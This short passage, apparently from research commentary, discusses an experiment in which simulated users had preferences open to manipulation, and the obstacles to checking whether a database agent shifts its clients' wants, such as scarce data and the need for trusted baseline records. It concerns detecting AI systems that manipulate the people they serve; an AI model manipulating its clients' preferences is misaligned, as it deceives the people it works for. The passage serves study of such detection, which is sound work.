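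The researchers gave the experiment's simulated users preferences that were worth manipulating. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, so modeling them could require much more varied data. A recommender collects many choices from each user, whereas a client may hire a database agent only once. Random messages would also be a poor baseline for an agent moving a database. The agent's developers would need records from an agent they already trusted, showing how clients' wants changed during similar jobs.
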